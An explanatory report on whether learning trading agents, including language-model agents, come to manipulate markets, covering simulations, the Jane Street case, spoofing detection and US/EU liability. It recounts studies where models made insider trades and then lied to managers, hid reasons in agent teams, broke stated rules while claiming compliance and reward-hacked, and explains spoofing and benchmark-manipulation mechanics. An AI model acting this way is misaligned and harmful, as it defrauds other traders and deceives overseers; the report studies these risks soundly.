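In this market, the daily price change is proportional to the square root of net demand, so four times as much net buying moves the price only twice as far. The paper's title claims that manipulation cycles require this square-root relationship. The argument relies on two simplified equations, one for the price and one for the institution's holdings, with a smooth rule in place of the neural network.

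With square-root impact, those equations have a tipping point when the institution's capital is about 1.3% of the value of tradable shares. Below that level, the price and the institution's holdings settle down, and above it they cycle indefinitely. With linear impact, there is no tipping point and there are no cycles.

However, the simplified equations may not describe what a learning agent would do. Zhou and colleagues did not test this directly by training a network in the full market with linear impact. When they trained networks whose capital was only 1% of the market's value, below the tipping point, the networks still found profitable strategies. The necessity claim therefore applies only to lasting cycles, not to profitable manipulation.

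Mizuta's market is also evidence against a broader reading of the title. Its prices come from individual orders in an order book rather than a square-root rule, and manipulation was profitable there because other traders followed the trend. Either curved price impact or trend-following can therefore make a round trip profitable. Neither 2026 study tested its agent against traders who could learn to anticipate it.

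### Trading at a loss to move a benchmark

A manipulator that holds contracts tied to a benchmark can afford to lose money on the trades that move the benchmark. According to Zhang (2019), such contracts are often much larger in volume than the trades that determine the benchmark, so a trader may be able to change the value of a large bet with a small purchase.

One common benchmark is the volume-weighted average price, which is the total money spent divided by the number of shares traded. Suppose 100 shares trade at 100 dollars, and a manipulator then buys 10 more at 102. The benchmark rises from 100 to about 100.18. If the shares are really worth 100, the manipulator has overpaid by 20 dollars. But if the manipulator also holds 1,000 contracts that each gain a dollar for every dollar the benchmark rises, those contracts gain about 182 dollars, for a net profit of about 162.

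In general, suppose others trade *N* shares at the normal price and the manipulator buys *m* shares at a premium of *d*. It overpays by *md* and raises the benchmark by *md*/(*N* + *m*). With *H* contracts, its profit is

$$md\left(\frac{H}{N+m}-1\right)$$

The strategy is profitable whenever the manipulator holds more contracts than the total number of shares traded, which is 110 in the example. The profit comes from the gap between contracts and trades that Zhang describes. The manipulator would need fewer contracts if its buying also raised the price of other people's trades.

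The volume-weighted average is nevertheless one of the better benchmark designs. In *Robust Benchmark Design*, Duffie and Dworczak show that it is the best unbiased choice among weighted averages when the benchmark's administrator cannot detect traders who split up their orders. If every trade counted equally, a manipulator could gain influence by splitting one purchase into ten. Weighting by volume removes that advantage. A volume-weighted average is also harder to abuse than a benchmark based on banks' own reports, such as Libor, the interest rate involved in a manipulation scandal that became public in the early 2010s.

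### From a written strategy to a learned one

*An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* (Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman, 2019) simulated this kind of manipulation in an order book with ten ordinary traders and one manipulator. The benchmark was the volume-weighted average price over the whole session. The manipulator held contracts equivalent to 40 units of the asset, betting on either a rise or a fall in the benchmark, while no trader could hold more than 10 units of the asset itself.

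Their first manipulator was a hand-written program. It traded like the others but moved all its prices up or down by a set amount, depending on whether it was meant to raise or lower the benchmark. The researchers allowed five amounts from 0 to 5,000, in a market where the asset was worth about 100,000. They also let the ordinary traders choose how readily to accept the best price on offer, and looked for combinations in which nobody would gain by switching. Every market they studied had such a combination in which the manipulator moved its prices by 2,500.

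The manipulator lost money on its trades but made more than that back on the contracts. The ordinary traders gained, because the manipulator paid them too much or sold to them too cheaply. The people on the other side of its contracts lost money, even though they might never trade in that market. In Byrd's spoofing simulation, by contrast, the traders who read the order book bore the losses.

In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, Shearer and Rauterberg (2022) then used deep reinforcement learning to generate strategies. The manipulator again earned less from trading and significantly more from the benchmark. Counting the manipulator's contracts, the combined profit of everyone in the market rose, at the expense of outsiders who had made the opposite bet.

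The manipulator's motive comes entirely from its payoff, which has two parts:

$$\text{total payoff} = \text{trading profit} + H \times \text{benchmark}$$

If *H* is zero, overpaying for the asset only reduces the payoff, so an agent trained on that payoff will learn not to overpay. If *H* is 40, every point on the benchmark is worth 40, and overpaying can be the best choice. Counting the outside contracts in the score is enough to create this incentive, even if the designer never mentions manipulation or adds any unusual action.

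A firm could easily give a trading program a reason to manipulate prices without meaning any harm. It might score the program on the profit of the firm's whole portfolio, to keep it from taking risks the firm already has elsewhere, and that portfolio may contain contracts whose value the program can influence. In the simulation, the researchers gave the agent a large outside stake because they wanted to study manipulation, so the agent only had to discover how to exploit it.

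### The allegations against Jane Street

An Indian case involves a similar combination of trades, although the regulator did not allege that a learning program devised them. In July 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) issued an interim order against Jane Street, an American trading firm, accusing it of manipulating share indexes on days when options on those indexes expired. An option's payout on its last day depends on the level of the index, so the index serves as the benchmark.

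SEBI's main example was Jane Street's trading on 17 January 2024. According to the order, the firm spent about 43.7 billion rupees that morning on bank shares and related futures, which supported the Bank Nifty index. At the same time, it built an options position more than seven times as large that would gain if the index fell. It sold the shares and futures later that day. SEBI calculated that the firm lost 616 million rupees on them and made 7.35 billion on the options.

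Jane Street denied manipulating the market and described its trading as ordinary index arbitrage. An arbitrageur who sees that options imply a lower index level than the shares do will buy the cheaper side and sell the more expensive one, which narrows the gap. Arbitrageurs can also lose on one side and gain on the other, so the loss on shares does not prove manipulation by itself. SEBI relied on the difference in size between the two sides, since an arbitrageur would normally keep them roughly equal.

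In July 2025, SEBI barred Jane Street from trading and ordered it to hand over 48.4 billion rupees in alleged illegal gains. Jane Street deposited the money, and SEBI lifted the ban later that month. In September 2025, the firm appealed to India's Securities Appellate Tribunal, arguing that SEBI had withheld documents the firm needed for its defence.

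## What do trading agents built on language models do?

The agents described so far could only trade and place or cancel orders, and they had no information about the law. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. Its training text includes material about market rules and people who broke them. It can give reasons for an order, refuse an instruction, and write messages that other traders read. An agent that uses a language model could therefore spread false information as well as place false orders.

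### A trader that can post

In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) gave a reinforcement-learning trader that could not read or write a way to post on social media. About every 30 seconds, the trader chose a number of shares to buy or sell and a "sentiment" towards the share, from −1 to 1. Byrd's program turned the sentiment into words such as "extremely negative" and passed them to Llama 3.2, a small language model from Meta, which wrote a post as an opinionated stock analyst who felt that way.

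One other trader read the posts. About once a minute, it sampled recent ones at random, used another language model to label each as positive, neutral or negative, and traded in the direction of the strongest label. The rest of the market was a replay of recorded Nasdaq orders for eight stocks and one fund over five days.

The learning trader's reward was the percentage change in the value of its portfolio since its last action. It contained nothing about the posts, their accuracy or the other trader.

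Averaged over the nine securities, the learning trader made 533 dollars per one-hour session when it could not post and 803 dollars when it could. Byrd concludes that it learned to use its posts to influence the other trader. That may be true, but the evidence for it is thin:

- Profits varied by thousands of dollars from session to session. Judging by the spreads Byrd reports, the 270-dollar gain has a standard error of about 200 dollars if the sessions are independent, so it could be chance. On Nvidia, the agent averaged 1,040 dollars when it traded without the post reader, 751 with the reader but no posting, and 1,273 with posting.
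- The post reader lost only about two dollars more per session once the agent could post. If the posts did work, nearly all the extra profit came from the recorded orders, which could not react.
- The agent added about two posts a minute to a feed that gained roughly a hundred. Byrd does not say how many of them the reader saw.
- All these profits come from the same hour of data on which the agent had trained. In a test without the post reader, its average profit fell from 518 dollars in that hour to 20 dollars in a later half-hour.

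Byrd also does not compare the agent's posts with its trades. If the agent was running a pump-and-dump (buying shares, talking them up and then selling them), its posts should have been most enthusiastic shortly before it sold. Without that comparison, we can only infer from the profits that it chose misleading sentiment.

At most, the agent learned which sentiment to pair with each trade. Byrd built in the rest, including the posting channel, a post after every action, and a reader that never learned to ignore the feed. The agent did not need to learn to make false statements either, because Llama generated them regardless of what the agent was doing. For example, one post described a sale of 10,000 shares that had not happened.

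Real language-model traders might be harder to fool than Byrd's post reader. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, cites Federal Reserve experiments in which such agents followed the crowd less than human subjects did. But it also cites a study in which models copied analysts' ratings from their prompts, and it notes that nobody has tested which tendency is stronger in live markets.

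Llama's knowledge of the law was no safeguard in this experiment, because it was prompted for an analyst's opinion and was not told that the "analyst" was trading the share. A language model can object to a scheme only if it has enough information to recognise it. A model that takes part in a scheme also may not have devised it. In *Your Agent Says Yes*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) placed Claude Haiku 4.5 agents in a simulated exchange, where the agents staged a pump-and-dump because their role prompts told them to.

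### The insider-trading test of 2023

A better-known test let the language model make the trading decision. *An AI bot performed insider trading and deceived its users* (Hogg, 2023) describes the test, which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, presented at a British government summit in November 2023. OpenAI's GPT-4 played "Alpha", which managed investments for an invented company in financial trouble. It received a tip about a surprise merger and a warning that management would not be happy to discover it had traded on the tip.

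At first the model declined to trade because of the risk. The user then added that the merger announcement was hours away, that a downturn might put the company out of business, and that everyone was counting on Alpha. The model bought the shares. It told its manager that it had based the trade on market information and internal discussion, and when she asked whether it had known about the merger, it said it had not.

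Insider trading, or trading on confidential information, is a different offence from manipulation and does not necessarily distort the price. The test matters here because the model broke a rule it had just cited as a reason not to trade, then lied about it. It had not been trained on trading profit, so the pressure came entirely from the prompt.

The video showed only one conversation. *Chat Bankman-Fried*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mentions earlier failed attempts to reproduce the first part of the experiment.

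That post discusses *Chat Bankman-Fried?*, a 2025 study by Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues at the Bank of Italy. They asked models to play the head of a financial firm and tested whether they would misuse customers' assets to repay the firm's debts. The post offers a "hunch" that most of the models acted as if "breaking the law is just another cost term". If so, a model might break the law whenever the profit exceeded the expected penalty, like the trader in the grid model by Martínez-Miranda and colleagues.

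### Retests on newer models

The Aithos Foundation, a research group, repeated the insider-trading test on seven models in November 2025. *Minor wording changes produce major shifts in AI behavior* reports 300 runs for each of 36 rewordings of the same dilemma. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B refused every time. Models from DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba often made the trade, and how often depended heavily on trivial details. Meta's Llama 3.3 made the trade in 88% of runs when its employer was called Phoenix Asset Management and in 43% when it was called Meridian Partners.

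A follow-up by the same group, *Published safety prompts may create evaluation blind spots*, used 200 rewordings of different lengths. Claude Sonnet 4 again never traded. Llama 3.3 traded in more than 85% of runs with the published wording but in only 1% with much shorter versions. Aithos suspects that the published scenario had entered training data and taught some models to imitate the misconduct. Alternatively, the short versions may have put less pressure on the model. In either case, Llama could evidently recognise the offence, since it almost always refused on the short versions, yet it usually committed the same offence with the published wording.

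*When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of three. In each team, one agent gathered information, one recommended a trade, and one made the decision and reported to management. The study tested seven open models from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families, all much older than the study itself. The instructions ranged from ethical to ruthless, but none told the agents to use the tip or hide it.

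| | Single agents | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| Made the insider trade | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Made the trade, hid the reason and kept hiding it when questioned | 31.0% | 62.2% |

When they made the trade, single agents kept up the deception 88% of the time and teams 91% (the second row divided by the first). So working in a team made the trade much more likely but hardly changed how often the deception continued afterwards. Teams may have traded more often because the deciding agent received a colleague's recommendation to buy and had less cause to question it. The exact percentages deserve some caution, because the study used the published scenario and included Llama 3.3, which Aithos had found to be unusually sensitive to the scenario's wording.

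The evidence on deception in newer models is more encouraging but less specific to trading. In March 2026, Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reported low rates of covert deception in a nearly finished version of GPT-5.4.

### Traders with the rules in front of them

*ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models follow routine trading rules in their prompts. Each model started with 100,000 dollars and made three decisions a day for ten simulated days. The rules varied by market. For example, the version based on mainland China banned short selling (selling borrowed shares), selling shares on the day of purchase, and trading at prices more than 10% away from the previous close. The simulator rejected any order that broke a rule or that the model could not afford.

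| Model | Orders rejected | Orders that broke a market rule | Rejected, cautious persona | Rejected, aggressive persona | Sessions with no orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.9% | 8.0% | 3.2% | 14.6% | 42.5% |
| Claude Fable | 11.5% | 11.5% | 9.2% | 13.7% | 10.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 18.9% | 11.8% | 9.0% | 28.8% | 17.2% |

Astra's low rejection rate is partly due to inactivity, because Luo and colleagues counted a session without orders as having no rejections. Excluding those sessions raises the rate to about 15% for Astra and about 13% for Claude Fable.

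All three models had more orders rejected when told to maximize profit than when told to seek good returns within the rules. Telling them to avoid detection had no consistent effect. The prompts were tested on different price paths, which may explain part of the difference.

Some violations were probably mistakes, because the prompt did not include how many shares the model had bought that day, which it needed for the same-day rule. But adding that number left the violation rates much the same, at 7.8% for Astra and 12.3% for Claude Fable, though few sessions allowed a direct comparison. In an earlier run, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote that a share's 15.4% rise was far outside the 10% limit, tried to sell the share at that price anyway, and stated that the order complied with every rule.

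These orders could not have manipulated the market because the prices were fixed in advance. But the study shows that a model's reply can contain both a correct statement of a rule and an order that breaks it, so the explanation does not reliably indicate whether the order is lawful.

### Does knowing the rules help once profit is the reward?

The prompts in these tests put the models under pressure to make money, but the models' developers had not trained them on trading profit. Such training could have very different effects from a prompt, because reinforcement learning changes the model's weights and a prompt does not.

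Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, come closest to testing this. They trained small open language models of up to four billion parameters on the profits the models earned in a simulated trading market and in a game where two firms set prices. They looked for collusion, in which firms keep prices high and punish any rival that undercuts them.

A model's strategy in the pricing game depended on the rival it trained against. It learned to keep prices high against a rival that copied its last price, and to match the cuts of a rival that kept undercutting it. Although a price war would have stopped the undercutting and been profitable, the model never learned to start one because it hardly ever tried. When Tran and Yu forced price wars into the training, the models learned to use them, but in three runs out of four they did so mostly in situations like the forced ones.

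This suggests that knowing the rules could protect against manipulation by making it too rare for training to reinforce. Tran and Yu's method runs eight sessions at a time and reinforces what the model did in the more profitable ones, so it cannot reinforce something the model never does. Suppose training runs 1,000 such groups, or 8,000 sessions. A model that spoofs in one session in a million has less than a 1% chance of spoofing even once during training. If it spoofs in one session in a hundred, it will do so about 80 times, and each profitable instance will make the next more likely.

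The refusals in the Aithos tests do not settle which of these cases applies. GPT-5 refused in all of its roughly 10,800 runs, but that is consistent with a true compliance rate of up to about 0.03%, which would produce two or three examples in 8,000 sessions. The rate in training might also be quite different. The insider-trading scenario includes an explicit warning, whereas each step of a spoof is an ordinary order or cancellation, so a model might drift into the pattern without describing it as spoofing. Models seem to spoof little without profit training. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on ordinary trading tasks, and the only rule alerts it recorded for them were for trading with themselves.

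A language model's knowledge of market manipulation could also help it find manipulative strategies. Byrd's spoofing agent had to discover the right sequence of orders by chance, but a language model that has read about the Coscia case could carry out the whole sequence on its first attempt. The knowledge that makes a model more likely to refuse to manipulate a market also makes it more capable of doing so if it doesn't refuse, and training the model to make a profit reinforces only that capability.

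The model's written reasons might not reveal the change either. In Tran and Yu's pricing game, most of the untrained models that wrote about price wars never started one. A reward based only on profit would not depend on whether a model described its trades accurately.

None of these studies trained a large language model to make money in a market where false orders or false posts would pay. Tran and Yu's models are too small to represent the ones a trading firm would use, and the results concern collusion rather than deception. A good experiment would take a model that reliably refuses the insider trade, train it in a market like the one where Byrd's agent learned to spoof, and measure how often it spoofs as training progresses. Repeating the insider-trading test afterwards would show whether the model still refuses.

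## Has learned manipulation been found in real markets?

By late 2026, no regulator or court was known to have attributed manipulation to a strategy that an algorithm had learned unprompted. It may still have happened, since outsiders would struggle to recognise it, but few firms seem to have used agents that could learn to manipulate.

Recent spoofing cases still involve human traders. In May 2026 the CFTC fined a New York trader $200,000 for allegedly placing false orders in Treasury bond futures. According to Orrick's *CFTC fines trader $200K for alleged ‘spoofing’ in Treasury futures market* (2026), he headed a trading desk at a global financial institution and allegedly spoofed about 50 times in 2019 to get better prices in related futures and bonds. Bloomberg Law's *New York Trader to Pay CFTC $200,000 Over Alleged Spoofing* (2026) reports that he neither admitted nor denied the allegations.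 The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes parallel spoofing actions by the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission against the founder of an investment fund.

EU energy and financial regulators discussed "trends in manipulative behaviour based on algorithmic trading" at a meeting in Paris in November 2025, according to Mondo Visione's *Algorithmic Trading Tops The Agenda Of The Financial And Energy Regulators’ Forum* (2025). That description also covers hand-written programs such as Coscia's, so it doesn't show that the regulators were discussing learned manipulation.

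Enforcement is also slow. The Treasury futures case ended more than six years after the last alleged spoof. If a learning agent had started spoofing in 2024, a case on the same timetable would end around 2030.

### Are firms using agents that could learn it?

The most direct evidence comes from the Dutch Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM), which in 2022 surveyed and interviewed a sample of the high-frequency trading firms it supervises. The AFM reported in *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms* (2023) that these firms used machine learning in 80% to 100% of their algorithms for trading shares and futures, but it found no reinforcement learning. The models predicted prices, and fixed rules written by programmers determined which orders to send, change or cancel.

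A model trained to make accurate predictions, rather than to profit from its orders, cannot learn to spoof by itself. The AFM, the Dutch financial markets regulator, reported that it had not encountered an algorithm learning to manipulate. This is little evidence about reinforcement learning, because the AFM's sample contained no reinforcement-learning agents. The sample was also small and Dutch, and the AFM warned that it did not represent high-frequency trading in general.

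Fixed rules are not a complete safeguard either. A firm might test many versions of its rules in the live market and keep whichever earned the most. That would be a slow version of Mizuta's search, and it could select a manipulative rule that nobody intended.

Some of the firms told the AFM that they might adopt reinforcement learning soon. Two later documents suggest that highly autonomous trading was still uncommon. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) concludes that autonomous AI trading models "do not yet appear to be in widespread production". The AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) describes fully autonomous trading by AI agents as "not widespread" and usually subject to human approval.

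However, an agent can learn to spoof without being fully autonomous. Byrd's agent only placed and cancelled orders in one share. A firm could run a similar agent while its staff chose the shares, set the limits and approved each new version. The AFM's 2026 report discusses self-learning algorithms that time and place orders, but it doesn't give the number of firms using them.

### What regulators predict

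Regulators have predicted far more than they have observed. In its 2023 study, the AFM said a reinforcement-learning algorithm would probably learn to manipulate the market if it could profit by fooling other algorithms. It based this partly on discussions with academics.

The Bank of England's financial policy committee similarly warned in 2025 that advanced models might learn that extreme volatility benefits the firms they serve, according to The Guardian's *Bank of England says AI software could create market crisis for profit* (2025). This was conjecture, and the Bank did not think such models were in wide use. In April 2026 the Bank told Parliament that it was simulating AI risks. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the tests were to focus on herding, where many traders do the same thing at once. They may reveal little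 about manipulation by a single agent.

The AFM's 2026 report gives spoofing as a hypothetical example of what a self-learning algorithm "may discover", although it introduces the risks it covers as "concrete vulnerabilities already emerging today". The real agent it describes alongside this example played a boat-racing game, going round in circles to collect bonus points and ignoring the finish line. The report also cites a 2017 spoofing simulation by Wang and Wellman, who programmed the spoofer themselves.

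The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, does not mention learned manipulation in its section on AI. ESMA's main concern there is that many small recalibrations could add up to a large, untested change in a model's behaviour. It suggests that firms consider retesting a model after they retrain it. This would matter for an agent that drifted into manipulation, although ESMA does not make that connection.

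None of this is independent evidence that learned manipulation happens in real markets, because the AFM draws on academic research, much of it simulations like those described above.

### What order data show about spoofing

Researchers have found probable spoofing in market data, but they have to infer it from patterns of orders. Lee, Eom and Park's study of the Korea Exchange used data that identified traders, so it could link a large order to a later trade on the other side by the same trader. The researchers still identified spoofs using fixed thresholds for the orders and the sequence of actions, so they were inferring intent.

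The Korean study found that spoofers favoured companies with less transparent management, according to *Detecting spoofing in high frequency trading using machine learning techniques* by Veryzhenko, Nasrallah and Garcia. That makes sense, since traders who know less about a company have more reason to rely on the order book. The Korean study came out in 2013, so the spoofers in it were almost certainly people or programs that people had designed.

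Without trader identities, researchers can test only whether an order would have worked as a spoof. Fabre and Challet did this for bitcoin orders on Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. They trained a small neural network to predict how the price would move in the second after each new order. They imagined a trader who wanted to sell 100 dollars' worth of bitcoin at the best ask, and calculated whether adding a given buy order would raise that trader's expected profit. For sell orders, they did the same with a trader who wanted to buy.

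They applied this test to 88 million orders from four days in December 2024. Of these, 8.6 million were large (worth at least $4,500), and they flagged about 31% of the large orders. A basis point in the table is a hundredth of a percent.

| | Flagged large orders | Other large orders |
|---|---|---|
| Average size (dollars) | 25,291 | 15,980 |
| Average distance from the best price (basis points) | 7.45 | 4.06 |
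| Average price move in the next second (basis points) | 0.15 | 0.05 |

Any expected gain above zero, however small, was enough for an order to be flagged, and an honest order could have the same effect on the price, so the 31% does not estimate how much spoofing took place. Fabre and Challet also found bursts of flagged orders with similar round-number sizes, which probably came from a single trader. These bursts are better evidence of a deliberate strategy, but Fabre and Challet acknowledge that market makers also place orders at several prices at once.

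Almost none of the flagged orders were at the best price. Fabre and Challet take this as evidence against models such as García Arenas's, in which the spoofer places its large order there. But their method makes this result likely, because it can flag only orders with very little chance of trading. If an average flagged order traded by accident, selling the bitcoin again would cost about 13 dollars in fees, while avoiding the same fee on the 100-dollar sale saves five cents. The Korean study supports the claim better, since it also found spoof orders far from the best price.

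The dates are a further problem. The paper dates the training data to early December 2022 and the flagged orders to the same week of December 2024. One of the years may be a misprint. If both are right, the network was two years out of date when the researchers used it.

### Could an investigator recognise a learned strategy?

Order data alone probably can't show whether a spoof was learned or designed, because it records orders, cancellations and trades but not how the trader arrived at them. Byrd's detector was trained on a hand-written spoofer and depended on learned spoofs resembling it.

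Confirmed examples are also scarce, because labelling an order as a spoof usually takes an investigation. Veryzhenko and colleagues therefore trained a detector on a simulated market in which one of 1,101 traders was a programmed spoofer. It missed 1.4% of the simulated spoof orders and gave almost no false alarms. They then applied it to orders from Euronext Paris. Those records show whether a trader is a high-frequency firm but not which orders were spoofs, so the error rates from the simulation may not apply to the real orders. The detector might also miss a learned strategy that differed from the programmed one.

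Regulators can learn more than outside researchers because they can identify the firm that sent an order. They may still have trouble identifying the program responsible, especially when a firm runs several at once, as ESMA points out. In that case they would need the firm's internal records. The AFM proposes that firms document each version of a model, its retraining, changes to its objective and any human intervention. With such records, an investigator could check whether a suspicious pattern first appeared after retraining, and whether anyone had changed the code or the reward at the same time.

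Investigators have had little reason to look for learned manipulation, because US spoofing cases depend on proof of intent. If investigators found manipulative trading that nobody had planned, they might drop the case or settle it as a failure of the firm's controls. The public might never find out that the strategy came from training.

The lack of cases counts against manipulation as extreme as in Byrd's simulation. Real firms would notice losses on that scale and probably complain, and the exchange could compare fill rates as it did for Coscia. The lack of cases is much weaker evidence against manipulation that earns far less, as in García Arenas's model and the simulations by Wang and colleagues.

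Regulators may learn more from work already under way. The AFM announced that in the third quarter of 2026 it would ask some firms and banks for their annual reviews of their trading algorithms, with machine learning as one focus. It is also developing detection models with the FCA and Oxford academics, according to FX Markets' *Dutch regulator in new push on algo manipulation*. The models are meant to detect harmful collusion between market makers' algorithms, so they may not detect spoofing by a single trader.

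### How real markets differ from the simulations

The most important difference is how the agent trains. An agent cannot learn to manipulate from recorded prices, as Mizuta's backtest illustrated, but it could learn to from live trading. Live learning is expensive, though, and few firms would let an agent try random actions on an exchange for days, as Byrd's agent could in simulation without costing anyone real money.

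A simulator with responsive traders avoids that expense but brings back the opportunity to manipulate. The better the simulator, the more likely a trick learned there is to work in the real market.

Learned spoofing would probably be harder in real markets. Byrd's agent was far faster than the traders it misled, but a real firm competes with others that are about as fast, and they might trade with a false bid before the firm can cancel it.

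Trading fees can discourage or encourage spoofing, depending on the type of order used. In Fabre and Challet's calculation, a market order on Coinbase costs 5 basis points, so buying and selling with market orders costs 10. That is more than 60 times the average price move after a flagged order, and it would wipe out the profit from a spoof like the one Byrd's agent learned. But limit orders are free in the same calculation, so the fee makes it more attractive to place a false order that helps a genuine limit order to trade, because the spoofer avoids paying 5 basis points for a market order.

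Unlike the traders who read the order book in Byrd's simulation, real traders can also adapt when they lose money. But the AFM warned in 2023 that a firm might take longer to notice that spoofing was misleading its model if the model combined order-book imbalance with hundreds of other inputs. Real markets may also contain more potential victims, since very few traders in Byrd's market read the order book, while the prediction models that the AFM examined relied mainly on it.

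Limits set by the firm offer some protection. EU rules require firms to cap the price, value and volume of their orders, the number of messages they send, and the repeated use of a strategy. According to ESMA, these controls are meant to catch erroneous orders, and many spoofs would pass them. False orders are usually close enough to the market price to satisfy a price limit, and layering keeps each order small. A strict message limit would hinder a spoofer more if it constantly cancelled and replaced its bids. The fixed rules that the AFM found in 2022 restrict a program much more, because they leave it no choice of actions to learn.

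Surveillance can stop manipulation if an alert leads the firm to switch the agent off, but it may not prevent an agent from learning to manipulate. Unless the alert also lowers the agent's reward, training will have favoured the strategy until the agent is switched off.

Larger models could find strategies that Byrd's small table could not represent. The AFM warned in 2023 that learned manipulation might extend across several markets, which would make it harder to detect. Fabre and Challet's model provides some evidence that this could work, since large bitcoin orders in the model also shifted the expected price of ether, another cryptocurrency. The alleged spoofing in the Treasury futures case relied on a similar link between related contracts. But greater capability does not always lead to manipulation, as Warlick's neural network showed.

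## Who is liable when no person intended the manipulation?

No court seems to have ruled on manipulation that a program learned by itself, so the example here is hypothetical. A trading firm trains an agent only to maximize profit and starts using it on 1 March. The agent places large bids, sells at the higher price they cause, and then cancels them. Nobody at the firm asked for this or has noticed it. On 20 March the exchange writes to ask why the firm cancels so many of its large orders. A compliance officer files the letter without replying, and the agent keeps doing this until the end of the month.

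In the United States, the firm has probably not committed spoofing before the letter arrives, although it may have broken rules on supervision and controls. In the European Union and Britain, regulators could probably fine it for manipulation from the first day, because the civil ban there depends on the orders' effect rather than their motive.

### The American spoofing ban

If the agent trades futures, the spoofing ban under which Coscia was convicted applies. Violating it requires an intent to cancel the order before it trades, and a single order can be enough. In its guidance, the CFTC (2013) wrote that reckless, negligent or accidental trading is not spoofing. But it refused industry requests to require manipulative intent as well, because the statute does not require it.

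The agent has something like Coscia's plan, because its policy determines when it will cancel a bid before it places that bid. With a table as small as Byrd's, an investigator could read the plan entry by entry. However, the ban applies to a person who bids with the intent to cancel, and a program is not a legal person. A company's intent normally has to come from somebody who works for it, and in this case nobody at the company had the plan.

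The statute has another gap, unrelated to learning, because it does not mention orders that expire. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024) point out in *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms* that their definition of manipulation is broader than the American one because it includes such orders, as the large ones in their model do expire. A court might well treat a one-second expiry as a cancellation arranged in advance.

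Congress also banned intentional or reckless disregard for orderly trading during the closing period, when the exchange determines its settlement price. The CFTC applies this ban to unfilled orders as well as trades, because unfilled orders can send false signals. A false bid that disrupts the market at the close could therefore be illegal even if someone was only reckless, whereas the same bid earlier in the day is spoofing only if someone intended to cancel it.

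### When is a firm reckless?

The CFTC can also use Rule 180.1, which bans manipulative and deceptive devices at any time of day and requires only recklessness. When the CFTC adopted the rule in 2011, it took its definition of recklessness from earlier court rulings. A person is reckless if they act so carelessly that they almost certainly knew what they were doing. The CFTC does not have to prove actual knowledge or any effect on the price. Negligence and honest mistakes are not enough.

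Before the letter, the firm's legal position would depend on what it saw in testing and on what careful firms normally do. The firm would look reckless if the test logs showed the agent cancelling large bids whenever they were about to be filled, and the engineers released it anyway because it made money. It would not look reckless if the engineers had checked for manipulation and found nothing.

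Liability is hard to establish when a firm never checked whether its agent was manipulating the market. If few of its competitors check either, the CFTC would struggle to show an extreme departure from ordinary care, although public warnings like the AFM's make a claim of ignorance less convincing. During the consultation on Rule 180.1, a trade group for petroleum marketers argued that a recklessness standard should place extra duties of diligence on anyone using automated trading systems. The CFTC adopted a recklessness standard but wrote that the rule created no new duties of inquiry or diligence.

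The firm's knowledge may also be scattered among its staff. An engineer might know that the agent often cancels large bids after selling, while only the compliance officer knows that the exchange has complained. US appeals courts disagree on whether the government can combine these pieces of knowledge. In 1987 the First Circuit let a jury add together what several bank employees knew, but other circuits have refused to construct a company's guilty state of mind in this way. The CFTC declined to rule the method out, partly because it gives companies a reason to get information to the right people.

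### If the agent trades shares

For shares, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would normally look first to the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Section 9(a)(2) bans trading that moves a price, or makes a market look active, for the purpose of getting others to trade. Section 10(b) bans manipulative and deceptive devices and requires *scienter*, a guilty state of mind.

Recklessness may be enough to establish scienter in manipulation cases, although *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation* (Rauterberg, 2025) takes scienter to mean intent. In 1998 a federal appeals court allowed the SEC to sue a trader for reckless participation in a market manipulation. But that trader was carrying out a stock promoter's scheme, and it is less clear that a firm can recklessly take part in a scheme that no person devised.

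Section 17(a)(3) of the Securities Act of 1933 bans business practices that operate as a fraud on the buyer, and the Supreme Court held in 1980 that negligence is enough for a civil case under it. An agent that displays false bids and then sells shares at the inflated price arguably defrauds the buyers in this sense. The SEC could try this argument against the firm in the scenario without showing that anyone knew about the spoofing.

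The rule that fits best comes from FINRA, the self-regulatory body that oversees US brokers. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 17-22* describes a ban, in force since December 2016, with no express intent element. It covers a frequent pattern with these features:

1. A trader enters several limit orders at various prices on one side of the market.
2. The level of supply and demand changes.
3. The trader enters orders on the other side, and they trade.
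4. The trader cancels the original orders.

An agent that learned to layer its bids would match this description, whatever its designers intended, but one that learned to place one large bid at a time would not, because the first feature requires several orders at different prices.

FINRA can also act quickly under this rule. A hearing panel generally meets within 15 days of the formal notice and must decide within ten days of receiving the transcript. The panel can order the firm to stop, or order a broker to cut off a client who is layering. FINRA expects to use this procedure only in extreme cases, after trying to resolve the matter with the firm.

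### Failure to supervise

Even if nobody is liable for the spoofing itself, the firm may be liable for failing to supervise its trading. A CFTC rule requires registered firms to diligently supervise how their staff and agents handle trading accounts. The CFTC treats a breach as a separate offence, so it does not have to prove that anyone spoofed. A firm that trades only its own money may not have to register, in which case the rule would not apply.

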